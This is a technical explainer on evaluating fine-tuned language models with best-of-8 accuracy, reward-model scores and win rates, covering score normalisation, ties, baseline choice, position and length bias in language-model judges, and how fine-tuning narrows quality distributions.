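When problems have a reference answer, researchers often report three accuracies from the same eight responses: pass@8, maj@8 and rm@8. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and a model's eight responses end in 15, 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12 and 9. The problem counts as solved under pass@8 because at least one response is correct, but not under maj@8, because the most common answer is 15. It counts as solved under rm@8 only if the reward model gives its highest score to one of the three correct responses.

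pass@8 is an upper limit for rm@8. If c of the M responses in a larger pool are correct, the estimate of pass@8 is

$$1-\frac{\binom{M-c}{8}}{\binom{M}{8}}.$$

maj@8 has no similar weighting by rank, because the winning answer depends on the whole set of eight. With a larger pool, researchers can average it over many random sets.

Zhang and colleagues' preliminary reward models did worse than a majority vote, and later results are similar. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, published in 2026, reports best-of-8 results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on four mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 72.7% with one greedy answer, 75.8% for maj@8 and 81.8% for pass@8. With ten reward models as selectors, rm@8 ranged from 71.5%, below the single greedy answer, to 76.1%, just above the majority vote.

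### Two published protocols

The 2024 report on Qwen2.5-Math gives these average accuracies (in per cent) on seven English-language benchmarks for two policies from the same generation:

| Policy | One greedy answer | maj@8 | rm@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 62.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Difference | 5.3 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The larger model leads in every column, but its lead is much smaller when a reward model can choose from eight answers. (The 7B model's seven published single-answer results actually average 63.3, which would make the first difference 4.9 points.)

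Part of the narrowing in the 72B model's lead over the 7B model comes from one benchmark, MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. The 72B model scored 80.8% there with one answer and 84.9% by majority vote, but only 80.1% when the reward model selected the answer (rm@8). Reward-model selection raised the 7B model's score from 71.9% to 78.7%. The 72B model's average lead also narrows when MMLU STEM is excluded, from 4.2 points with one answer to 2.0 at rm@8.

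On GSM8K, the 72B model leads by 95.9% to 95.2% with one answer but trails by 96.4% to 97.9% at rm@8. An unpaired 95% interval for that 1.5-point deficit is about ±1.3 points, and a paired interval would require the results for each problem. The reversal is weak evidence because GSM8K has the most striking result of the seven benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues produced the answers in the single-answer column by greedy decoding, whereas eight different responses require random sampling, so the column is not the n = 1 point on a best-of-n curve. The 72B model's 2.6-point gain, from 68.2 to 70.8, therefore combines the effect of selection with that of a different decoding method. Reporting the average accuracy of the eight sampled responses would separate the two effects.

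*AceMath* uses a different protocol for its benchmark of reward models. The team collected eight responses to each problem from each of eight language models, drew eight of the problem's 64 responses at random, recorded whether the reward model's choice was correct, and averaged the accuracy over 100 random seeds. This approximates the subset estimator, which would give the exact average over all sets of eight. Averaging over 100 seeds removes most of the noise from the choice of subset but adds no new problems or responses, so the spread between seeds would greatly understate the uncertainty of the result.

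The 64 candidates come from eight different models, so the benchmark compares selectors and cannot rank policies. The best selector, AceMath-72B-RM, reached 69.5%, compared with 68.5% for Qwen's 72B reward model and 65.0% for majority voting. Pass@8 was 77.2%.

The team also compared policies at rm@8. With one answer, AceMath-7B-Instruct scored 67.2% and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 68.2%. At rm@8, AceMath was ahead, with 73.0% to Qwen's 70.8%. However, AceMath's reward model selected the AceMath answers, while the Qwen figures came from Qwen's own report and used Qwen's reward model. As in the comparison of Qwen's two generations, the result may therefore reflect the difference between the reward models as well as the difference between the policies.

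## What does the reward-model score measure?

Accuracy measures such as rm@8 need reference answers, which most open-ended prompts lack. For these prompts, evaluators often report the average reward-model score of the selected responses. The score's scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores have a defined meaning.

### The unit of the score

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. Each extra point of difference multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7. A one-point lead therefore predicts a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, and a three-point lead predicts a 95% chance, or odds of 20 to 1.

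These odds measure how predictably people choose one response over another, not how much better it is. If nearly everyone prefers an answer with one typo corrected, its score will be much higher than the original's, even though the improvement is trivial. The scores may be almost equal after an important change if people disagree about which version is better.

People often disagree about how good a response is. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed datasets in which several people judged the same responses. In one, 43% of responses received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. In another, labellers took opposite sides on 46% of response pairs. A single score for each response can't distinguish such a pair from two equally good responses. Their reward model generates many scores for each response, so it can represent disagreement.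 But for best-of-n they usually average these scores, and penalising responses with widely varying scores improved selection by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The size of a lead also depends on how developers built the training pairs. Often the preferred response in each pair is the best of n samples from a model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, solved the case where the rejected response is a separate sample from the same model. With unlimited data, the learned score is

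$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so responses at percentiles u and v differ by (n − 1) log(u/v) points. A response at the 90th percentile leads a median one by 0.59 points if n = 2 and by 4.1 points if n = 8, although the two responses are the same in both cases. The 73% figure therefore applies to pairs that resemble the training pairs, and two policies' selected responses may not.

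If preference labels never conflict, they don't determine the scale of the scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the rejected response is always the worse one, widening the gap between the two scores always reduces the training loss, so the final scale depends on the limits of the reward model. The same reasoning applies to reward models trained to score correct mathematical solutions above incorrect ones, because the correct solution is always the preferred one in their training data.

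### Comparing scores across prompts

The term c(x) creates a problem for evaluation. Reward-model training normally compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this as a formal proposition. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as in this example with two equally valid sets of scores:

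| Prompt | Reference policy, set A | Fine-tuned policy, set A | Reference policy, set B | Fine-tuned policy, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does bread go stale faster in the refrigerator? | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Write a limerick about a heron | −3.0 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Average | −0.55 | 0.20 | 4.45 | 5.20 |

Set B adds ten points to the scores of both limericks. Both sets predict that labellers will prefer the fine-tuned policy's bread answer 62% of the time and its limerick 73% of the time. The bread answers appear better than the limericks in set A but much worse in set B. Comparing answers to the same prompt cannot show which set is right.

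The fine-tuned policy's average lead is 0.75 points in both sets, because the constant appears in both policies' scores and cancels:

$$[r(x,y_{\text{tuned}})+c(x)]-[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})+c(x)] = r(x,y_{\text{tuned}})-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

This works only if both policies answer the same prompts. If the reference policy answered only the bread question and the fine-tuned policy wrote only the limerick, the fine-tuned policy would trail by 3.9 points in set A and lead by 6.1 in set B. An evaluation that drops a failed response from one policy should therefore drop that prompt for the other policy too.

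Real reward models score responses to different prompts on different scales. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored 100 reference-policy responses to each of ten prompts and compared each score with its rank among the 100. The relationship between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt, so the same score could correspond to different ranks.

Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts could reduce the problem, because such comparisons would help to determine the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows them. However, labellers would have to compare responses to unrelated requests, such as a good limerick and a fair explanation of why bread goes stale.

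### Four ways to normalise a score

Suppose the eight bread answers scored in the first section came from the reference policy. Their mean score was 0.45 and their standard deviation was 0.93. The table converts three possible scores for a fine-tuned policy's answer to the same prompt:

| Raw score | Points above the reference mean | Standard deviations above the reference mean | Share of reference answers beaten |
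|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.4 | 0.875 |
| 5.0 | 4.55 | 4.9 | 1 |

**Centring** subtracts the reference policy's mean score on the same prompt. This removes c(x) and sets the reference policy's average to zero. Centred scores depend on the choice of reference policy, so they can't be compared across studies that use different ones. Centring also requires several reference responses per prompt. It doesn't change the difference between two policies on the same prompts. Shifting every score in the dataset by the same constant, as Stiennon and colleagues did to give human-written summaries an average of zero, doesn't remove the differences between prompts.

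**Dividing scores by a standard deviation** helps when comparing results from reward models with different scales, but one unit no longer corresponds to a 73% preference. Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt also changes how much each prompt counts. A gain of 0.1 points on a prompt where reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as much as a gain of two points where the standard deviation is two. Yet the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 52% preference for the smaller gain and 88% for the larger.

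**Calibration on held-out labels** converts score differences into probabilities that match people's actual choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it for any application that needs reliable confidence estimates. Platt scaling, one common method, takes a score difference d and fits the numbers a and b in

$$P = \sigma(a\,d + b)$$

to pairs with known preferences. If a = 1 and b = 0, the original formula was already right. If a = 0.5 and b = 0, a one-point lead predicts a preference of only 62%. *WildReward* (2026), which trained reward models on real users' interactions with language models, reports that after Platt scaling the predicted confidence differed from the actual accuracy by less than three percentage points on average.

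Calibration requires new labels, and a curve fitted to the reference policy's answers may be inaccurate for a fine-tuned policy's answers. Calibration quality can also vary by subject. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that consists mostly of picking the one correct response from four. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, but the association was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small mistake can make a whole response wrong. Calibrated probabilities also level off near 100%, so large gains of different sizes receive similar probabilities.

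**Conversion to a rank** replaces the score with the share of reference responses that score lower, counting ties as half. Balashankar and colleagues call this rank the "calibrated reward", although it uses no new labels. Like best-of-n selection, the rank depends only on the order of the scores, so their offset and scale don't matter. But it also discards how far apart the scores are. In the table, scores of 1.2 and 1.8 have the same rank. The average rank of a policy's responses equals the policy's win rate against the reference policy.

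Ranking a response accurately requires many reference responses. The team used 100 per prompt, which guarantees with 95% confidence that no rank for a given prompt is off by more than 0.14. With eight per prompt, the bound rises to 0.48, although these errors tend to cancel when averaged over many prompts.

### The size of a gain

Unlike a win rate, the average score depends on how far one response outscores another. Suppose two fine-tuned policies each beat the reference policy on 60 of 100 prompts and lose on the other 40, so both have a win rate of 60%. If the first wins by two points each time and loses by 0.2, its average score is 1.12 points above the reference policy's, while a second policy that wins by 0.2 and loses by two averages 0.68 points below it.

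A few extreme prompts can dominate the average difference in reward-model score between two policies. A policy that scores 0.1 points lower on 99 prompts and 20 points higher on one has an average gain of about 0.1 points. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 99.3% preference for a five-point lead, so extending that lead to 20 points adds less than one percentage point to the predicted preference, but it adds 15 points to the total used to calculate the average. An empty or garbled response from the other policy could produce such a lead. Reporting the median difference as well, or recalculating the average without the most extreme prompts, shows whether a few prompts account for the result.

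### Scores from the selector and from a separate evaluator

The reward model's score for the response it selects rises on average with n, even if the scores are random noise. Comparing two policies doesn't necessarily remove this effect, because the gain is larger for the policy with more variable scores. If two policies had normally distributed scores with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2, their average best-of-8 scores would differ by about 0.57 points, even if the extra variation were noise.

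A separate evaluator's score rises only if it tends to agree with the selector's. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ among responses to the same prompt, the expected gain at best-of-8 is

$$1.42\,\rho$$

standard deviations on the evaluator's scale. This is 0.71 standard deviations if ρ = 0.5. A gain on a separate evaluator is therefore better evidence of quality, although the two scorers may agree partly because they share errors. With an imperfect selector, true quality can even fall at large n while the selector's score keeps rising.

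### How accurate are current reward models?

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so random scores would achieve 25%. The "ties" domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and its score also reflects whether the reward model treats those answers alike. The table gives results (in per cent) for the best reward model in the paper and for a general language model used as a judge:

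| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Skywork model chose a wrong response on about one in three prompts with precise instructions, but on fewer than one in 50 prompts in the focus domain. How often a reward model errs in best-of-8 scoring therefore depends heavily on the test prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database covers 188 models on RewardBench 2 and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

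Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 tend to make better best-of-n selections. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' average benchmark scores and the average performance of their selections on other tasks.

A reward model that scores well on one benchmark can be inaccurate on another test. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7% on RewardBench 2 but only 52.3% when predicting which of two responses a person had preferred, close to the 50% expected by chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.2% on RewardBench 2 and 70.6% at predicting the preferred response.

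Newer tests also find substantial error rates. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with people's votes, excluding ties. A public reward model predicted the winner in 57% of coding comparisons and 71% of mathematics comparisons, and a proprietary one predicted it in 74% and 88%. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of individual users' preferences, the best frontier model scored below 76% in every domain. *OSReward* (2026) reports 89.7% for the best judge of computer-using agents, Claude Opus 4.8, just below the 90% that developers commonly want before using a reward model for training.

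Some of these errors reflect disagreement among people. Balashankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which human raters often agreed less than 77% of the time on dialogue and summarisation tasks. Their evaluator matched the human label in 76% to 78% of cases, so there may have been little room for improvement on those labels.

When comparing policies, an evaluator's overall accuracy matters less than whether its errors favour one policy. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models overvalue the responses of certain policies, and pairing responses by prompt doesn't remove this bias. The researchers corrected a reward model using scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. On responses from 24 policies, the corrected model's win rates agreed better with human preferences. The calibration data came from only two policies, but the improvement extended to others.

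## What does the win rate measure, and when does it disagree with the score?

A win rate records only which response the judge prefers on each prompt. Unlike an average score, it therefore doesn't depend on the reward model's scale or give extra weight to prompts with extreme scores. But it ignores the margin of each win, and it means little unless the opponent is also stated.

### Definition and ties

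Let p(y ≻ y′ | x) be the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. The win rate of policy A against policy B is

$$W(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A,\;y'\sim\pi_B}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

Evaluators usually estimate policy A's win rate against policy B by comparing one response from each policy on each of N prompts. If A wins w of these comparisons and ties t, the estimate is (w + t/2)/N. Counting a tie as half a win gives a policy a win rate of 50% against itself and makes the win rates of A and B add up to 100%.

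The win rate depends on how the evaluator counts ties. Suppose model A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 20. Its win rate is 60% under the usual convention, which counts a tie as half a win, and 67% if the evaluator drops the ties. If only outright wins count, it is 40%, which looks like a defeat even though A won twice as often as it lost.

The win rate depends on the prompts as well as on the policies. If policy A wins on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts, its win rate is 55% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If only a quarter of the prompts are about coding, its win rate is 47.5%, and A appears to be the worse policy.

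The choice of judge also matters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and used four language-model judges to compare the summaries. The judges ranked the summarisers in broadly similar orders, but their agreement on individual comparisons was only 0.29 to 0.52 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

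### Head-to-head comparisons and common baselines

The most direct way to test a fine-tuned policy is to compare it head-to-head with its reference policy. Comparing every pair in a large set of policies takes many more comparisons, since 20 policies form 190 pairs. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard therefore compare every model with one common baseline and rank them by their win rate against it.

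A ranking by baseline win rate need not match the head-to-head results. Win rates can even form a cycle when the judge is perfectly consistent, as in this example with three policies and three prompts:

| Prompt | Best response | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3. Each policy therefore has a 67% win rate against one of the other policies and 33% against the other. Average scores can't form a cycle like this, because they place all three policies on one scale.

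Judges can also be intransitive on a single prompt, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's prompts in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on about 4% of prompts when the three models it compared differed widely in quality, and on 8% when they were similar. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%.

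The team found no complete cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models when it averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over both orders of presentation. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Because of discrepancies like this one, only 20% of the models kept the same rank when each of the 20 served as the baseline in turn.

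More recent judges show few cycles once inconsistent verdicts are excluded. Zarei and colleagues looked at groups of three summaries of the same article and kept only those in which the judge chose the same winner for every pair, whichever summary came first. At most 1.7% of these groups contained a cycle. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups passed this filter, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, so the result is weak evidence about harder comparisons.

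The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 models using each as the baseline in turn, with five judges. Replacing the worst baseline with the best raised the rank correlation with human preferences by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Replacing the worst judge with the best raised it by 0.18 when every model was compared with every other. The team recommends comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer. When there is a natural baseline, such as the reference policy for a fine-tuned model, they recommend using it and drawing no conclusions about other pairs.

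### Is win rate the only valid measure?

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) asked which evaluations of a policy follow from preference data alone. They considered any function φ that takes a policy, an opponent, a distribution of prompts and the preference probabilities, and returns a number. They imposed two conditions on φ.

The preference-consistency condition covers the simplest case, with one prompt and one possible response from each policy. In this case, φ must equal h(p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response and h is a strictly increasing function. A response that the judge prefers more often must therefore receive a higher value.

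Prevalence-consistency requires φ to weight each case by how often it occurs. If a policy acts like policy 1 30% of the time and like policy 2 the other 70%, its value must be 0.3 times the value of policy 1 plus 0.7 times the value of policy 2. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Together, the two conditions determine the form of φ. Every policy is a mixture of policies that always give the same response, and every prompt distribution is a mixture of single prompts. By prevalence-consistency, φ is the weighted average over these simple cases, and by preference-consistency each case contributes h(p). Therefore

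$$\phi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi'}\big[h\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where π′ is the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath call this an h-win rate. If h leaves p unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. The function h has to act on each pair before the averaging. Applying a curve to each prompt's average win rate would violate prevalence-consistency.

The average reward-model score also belongs to this family if the Bradley-Terry formula holds and h is the log-odds function, log(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds for each pair then equal r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so φ is the policy's average reward minus the opponent's. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary win rate to the average score when Bradley-Terry holds. It does rule out measures such as a model's accuracy at ranking a fixed set of stored responses, because the model may rarely generate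 those responses itself.

The theorem also doesn't specify h, the opponent, the prompts or whose preferences count, so the evaluator must choose them. It concerns only preference data, so it gives no reason to ignore an answer key showing that the preferred response is false. Some developers may have good reason to reject prevalence-consistency, for example if they care most about the prompts on which a policy does worst.

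Best-of-8 accuracy violates prevalence-consistency when it is used to measure the underlying policy. Suppose one policy always answers a problem correctly and another always answers it incorrectly. With a perfect selector, their best-of-8 accuracies are 100% and 0%, which average 50%. A policy that imitates one or the other with equal probability each time it answers reaches 99.6%, because only one of its eight answers needs to be correct. The theorem still applies if the evaluator treats the selected answers as the output of a separate policy, π⁽ⁿ⁾, and measures how often people prefer them.

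### When the win rate and the score disagree

Suppose policy A scores 0.2 points higher than policy B on eight of ten prompts and 3 points lower on the other two. If the higher score wins each prompt, A has a win rate of 80%. Its mean score difference is

$$\frac{8\times 0.2-2\times 3}{10}=-0.44,$$

which favours B.

Much of this disagreement comes from counting a 0.2-point lead as a full win. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would prefer A's response 55% of the time on each of the eight prompts and 5% of the time on the other two. A's expected win rate among labellers is therefore 45%, so B is ahead on this measure too.

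Larger leads can make the disagreement persist, as the second row of this table shows:

| A's lead over B | Win rate if the higher score wins | Expected win rate under Bradley-Terry | Mean score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 on eight prompts, −3 on two | 80% | 45% | −0.44 |
| +2 on eight prompts, −10 on two | 80% | 70% | −0.40 |

In the second row, labellers would usually prefer A on eight prompts and almost never on two, but A's mean score is lower because the two large deficits outweigh the eight leads.

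A win rate based on people's votes is useful for deciding which policy most users would prefer on a typical prompt. It is also safer when the reward model's scale varies between prompts or its extreme scores are unreliable. The mean score is more useful for tracking small changes during training or comparing many policies on one scale, if the prompts and the reward model stay the same.

The mean score can draw attention to rare but serious failures, but it is a poor measure of how serious they are. A 3-point loss could come from dangerous advice or from an ugly layout that nearly everyone dislikes. A developer deciding whether to release policy A should read its responses to the two losing prompts and count serious failures separately.

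### Saturation

When the same model selects and judges the responses, best-of-8 beats single samples from the same policy 89% of the time even if the model's scores are random. A win rate of 89% is therefore not evidence of quality, and it leaves only 11 percentage points for further improvement.

Suppose scores are normally distributed, fine-tuning raises every score by half a standard deviation, and the opponent is always a single sample from the reference policy. With one sample per prompt, fine-tuning raises the win rate from 50% to 64%, a gain of 14 points. With best-of-8, it raises the win rate from 89% to 95%, a gain of 6 points. Sampling error also shrinks as win rates approach 100%, which partly offsets the loss of sensitivity.

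A baseline that is too strong causes the same problem. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, beat all the others on about 500 of Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help to rank the other models. With o3 as the baseline, two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts on average. The best baseline, o3 Mini, raised this to 61%.

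This increases the number of prompts needed to separate two similar models. Suppose one of them does better on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the baseline, getting 617 requires 1,372 prompts in total, almost twice the size of the benchmark. A baseline about as strong as the policies under test avoids most of this waste, which is one reason to give the opponent eight samples as well.

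### Position bias in language-model judges

A language-model judge usually reads the prompt and both responses, then names the better one. Its verdict can change when the responses swap places. When Zarei and colleagues required a choice between two summaries, their judges picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs, so position determined the verdict on those pairs. Their judges included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are weaker than the best current models.

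The problem persists with larger models and longer texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 contradicted its own verdict on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset when the order of the two responses was swapped.

Judges don't always favour the same position. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, the first response had an advantage on every criterion, including truthfulness and safety. Zarei and colleagues found that the favoured position depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second.

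Suppose a judge always picks the first response on 40% of pairs, and prefers policy A on 65% of the rest. A's win rate is 79% if its responses always come first and 39% if they always come second. Judging every pair in both orders gives 59%. This removes the advantage of position, but the pairs decided by position still pull A's win rate towards 50%. Reporting how often the two orders give contradictory verdicts shows how many pairs are affected.

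In Zarei and colleagues' tests of overall preference, allowing ties without any other change increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, partly because judges declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. In tests where judges assessed each criterion separately, allowing ties and having the judge first write an analysis of the summaries cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with doing neither. However, with both changes, judges chose the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs, and most of the other verdicts were ties. The team didn't test whether the new verdicts agreed better with people's.

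### Length bias and length-controlled win rates

Length bias matters for fine-tuning because some training methods make responses much longer. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. When the team held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%. The 74% may partly reflect quality, since a longer summary can include more of the important facts.

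*PRIMEAPE* tests this more directly, using pairs that human annotators had rated as ties. When the judge picked a winner from one of these pairs, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

Stronger judges appear less susceptible. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen judges on answers with controlled numbers of true and false statements. Some answers also contained authoritative-sounding phrases that added no information. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content, though it penalised obvious filler. The estimated bias was large for several cheap judges and close to zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. The evidence for the strongest judges is limited, and Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on only one set of 30 answers.

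A length-controlled win rate tries to estimate how often a policy would win if its responses were as long as the opponent's. AlpacaEval 2.0 fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) gives the model as

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(\alpha\tanh(\Delta\ell)+\beta d+\gamma\big),$$

where Δℓ is the standardised difference in length, d is the difficulty of the instruction, and the fitted constant γ captures the policy's remaining advantage. Setting Δℓ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, if α = 1, tanh(Δℓ) = 0.6, βd = 0 and γ = 0.2, the predicted win rate falls from 69% to 55% when the length difference is removed.

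Correcting for length can change the conclusion about a training method. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, a 2025 comparison of alignment methods, reports that most methods raised a small model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval, but many lowered its length-controlled win rate. The best method had a raw win rate of about 36% and a length-controlled win rate of about 17%. In the Thai-English translation study, the two measures differed by only one or two points.

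Length control also appears to improve rankings. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and people's votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.63 to 0.82. But the human ranking had also been adjusted for style, so some of this agreement may come from making similar adjustments to both.

The correction depends on an assumption that comparisons alone can't test. Suppose each response has a quality θ and a length x, and the judge's log-odds of preferring response a to response b are

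$$\theta_a-\theta_b+c(x_a-x_b).$$

Adding δx to the quality of every response and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether the judge favours long answers or the long answers are better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed that 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c. AlpacaEval's regression can estimate a length effect because it has no separate quality term for each response, but we can call that effect bias only if we assume that the longer responses weren't better.

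When the assumption fails, the correction removes credit for real quality. On one set of LLMBar pairs, designed so that the worse answer looks attractive, a correction fitted to human labels raised a judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. But on SummEval, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher, the method found 52% of the best summaries before correcting for length and 43% after. A small set of trusted human labels can help determine whether the assumption holds. The judge can also compare short and long versions of the same content, which measures the length effect directly.

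Length control has a further limitation in best-of-n evaluation, because it adjusts the verdicts only after the selector has chosen the responses. If the selector picked the longest of eight responses on every prompt, the regression can't recover a better, shorter response that the selector rejected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that removing the overall correlation between length and reward-model score can leave a correlation among the responses to each prompt, and that this remaining correlation affects which response best-of-n selects.

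### Four judges and three people

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model judges with people on the same pairs of responses. The team collected one response to each of 150 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and another from the same model afterwards. Four judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B) compared the anonymised responses in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. Three people without expert training also judged every pair, and the team took their majority verdict.

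The table gives the results for the trained policy, in per cent. The last two columns follow from the published counts.

| Evaluator | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language-model judges (range) | 56.7–62.0 | 23.3–26.7 | 14.7–16.7 | 70.0–73.7 | 77.3–80.9 |
| Human majority | 50.7 | 40.7 | 8.7 | 71.0 | 85.4 |

The main difference between people and the judges is that people declared more ties. People gave the trained policy fewer wins than the judges did, so the judges seem to overrate it when only wins are counted, but people also gave it fewer losses. With ties counted as half a win, its win rate among people is 71.0%, which is within the judges' range. With ties dropped, people favoured it more strongly than any of the judges did.

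Weng and colleagues describe the experiment as a diagnostic check. With 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the human win rate runs from about 66% to 76%, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several points between people and judges. People and judges could also produce similar overall win rates while choosing different winners on individual prompts.

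## What does best-of-8 show about fine-tuning that single samples do not?

The average score of single samples measures the centre of a policy's quality distribution. Best-of-8 also depends on the upper tail, the best answers the policy gives reasonably often. Fine-tuning can move the centre and the tail by different amounts, so a policy can improve a lot on single samples and very little at best-of-8.

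### The centre and the upper tail

Suppose the quality of a reference policy's answers to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fine-tuning raises the mean to 1 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.4. A perfect selector picks the best of n answers from each policy. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of reference answers needed for the best of them to be, on average, at least as good as the tuned policy's best of n.

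| n | Reference policy | Tuned policy | Tuned policy's lead | Reference answers needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.41 | 0.38 | 8 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 0.15 | 11 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.71 | −0.06 | 15 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.83 | −0.24 | 19 |

The tuned policy leads by 1.0 on single samples but by only 0.15 at best-of-8, and it falls behind from n = 13. Its head-to-head win rate drops from 82% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 8. If m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the lead is

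$$(\mu_{\text{tuned}}-\mu_{\text{ref}})-(\sigma_{\text{ref}}-\sigma_{\text{tuned}})\,m_n = 1-0.6\,m_n.$$

Since m_n grows without limit, a policy with a narrower normal distribution falls behind once n is large enough, however far fine-tuning raised its mean. If fine-tuning had left the standard deviation at 1, the lead would have stayed at 1.0 for every n. The drop from 1.0 to 0.15 is therefore evidence that the distribution narrowed, which can't be seen from the single-sample average.

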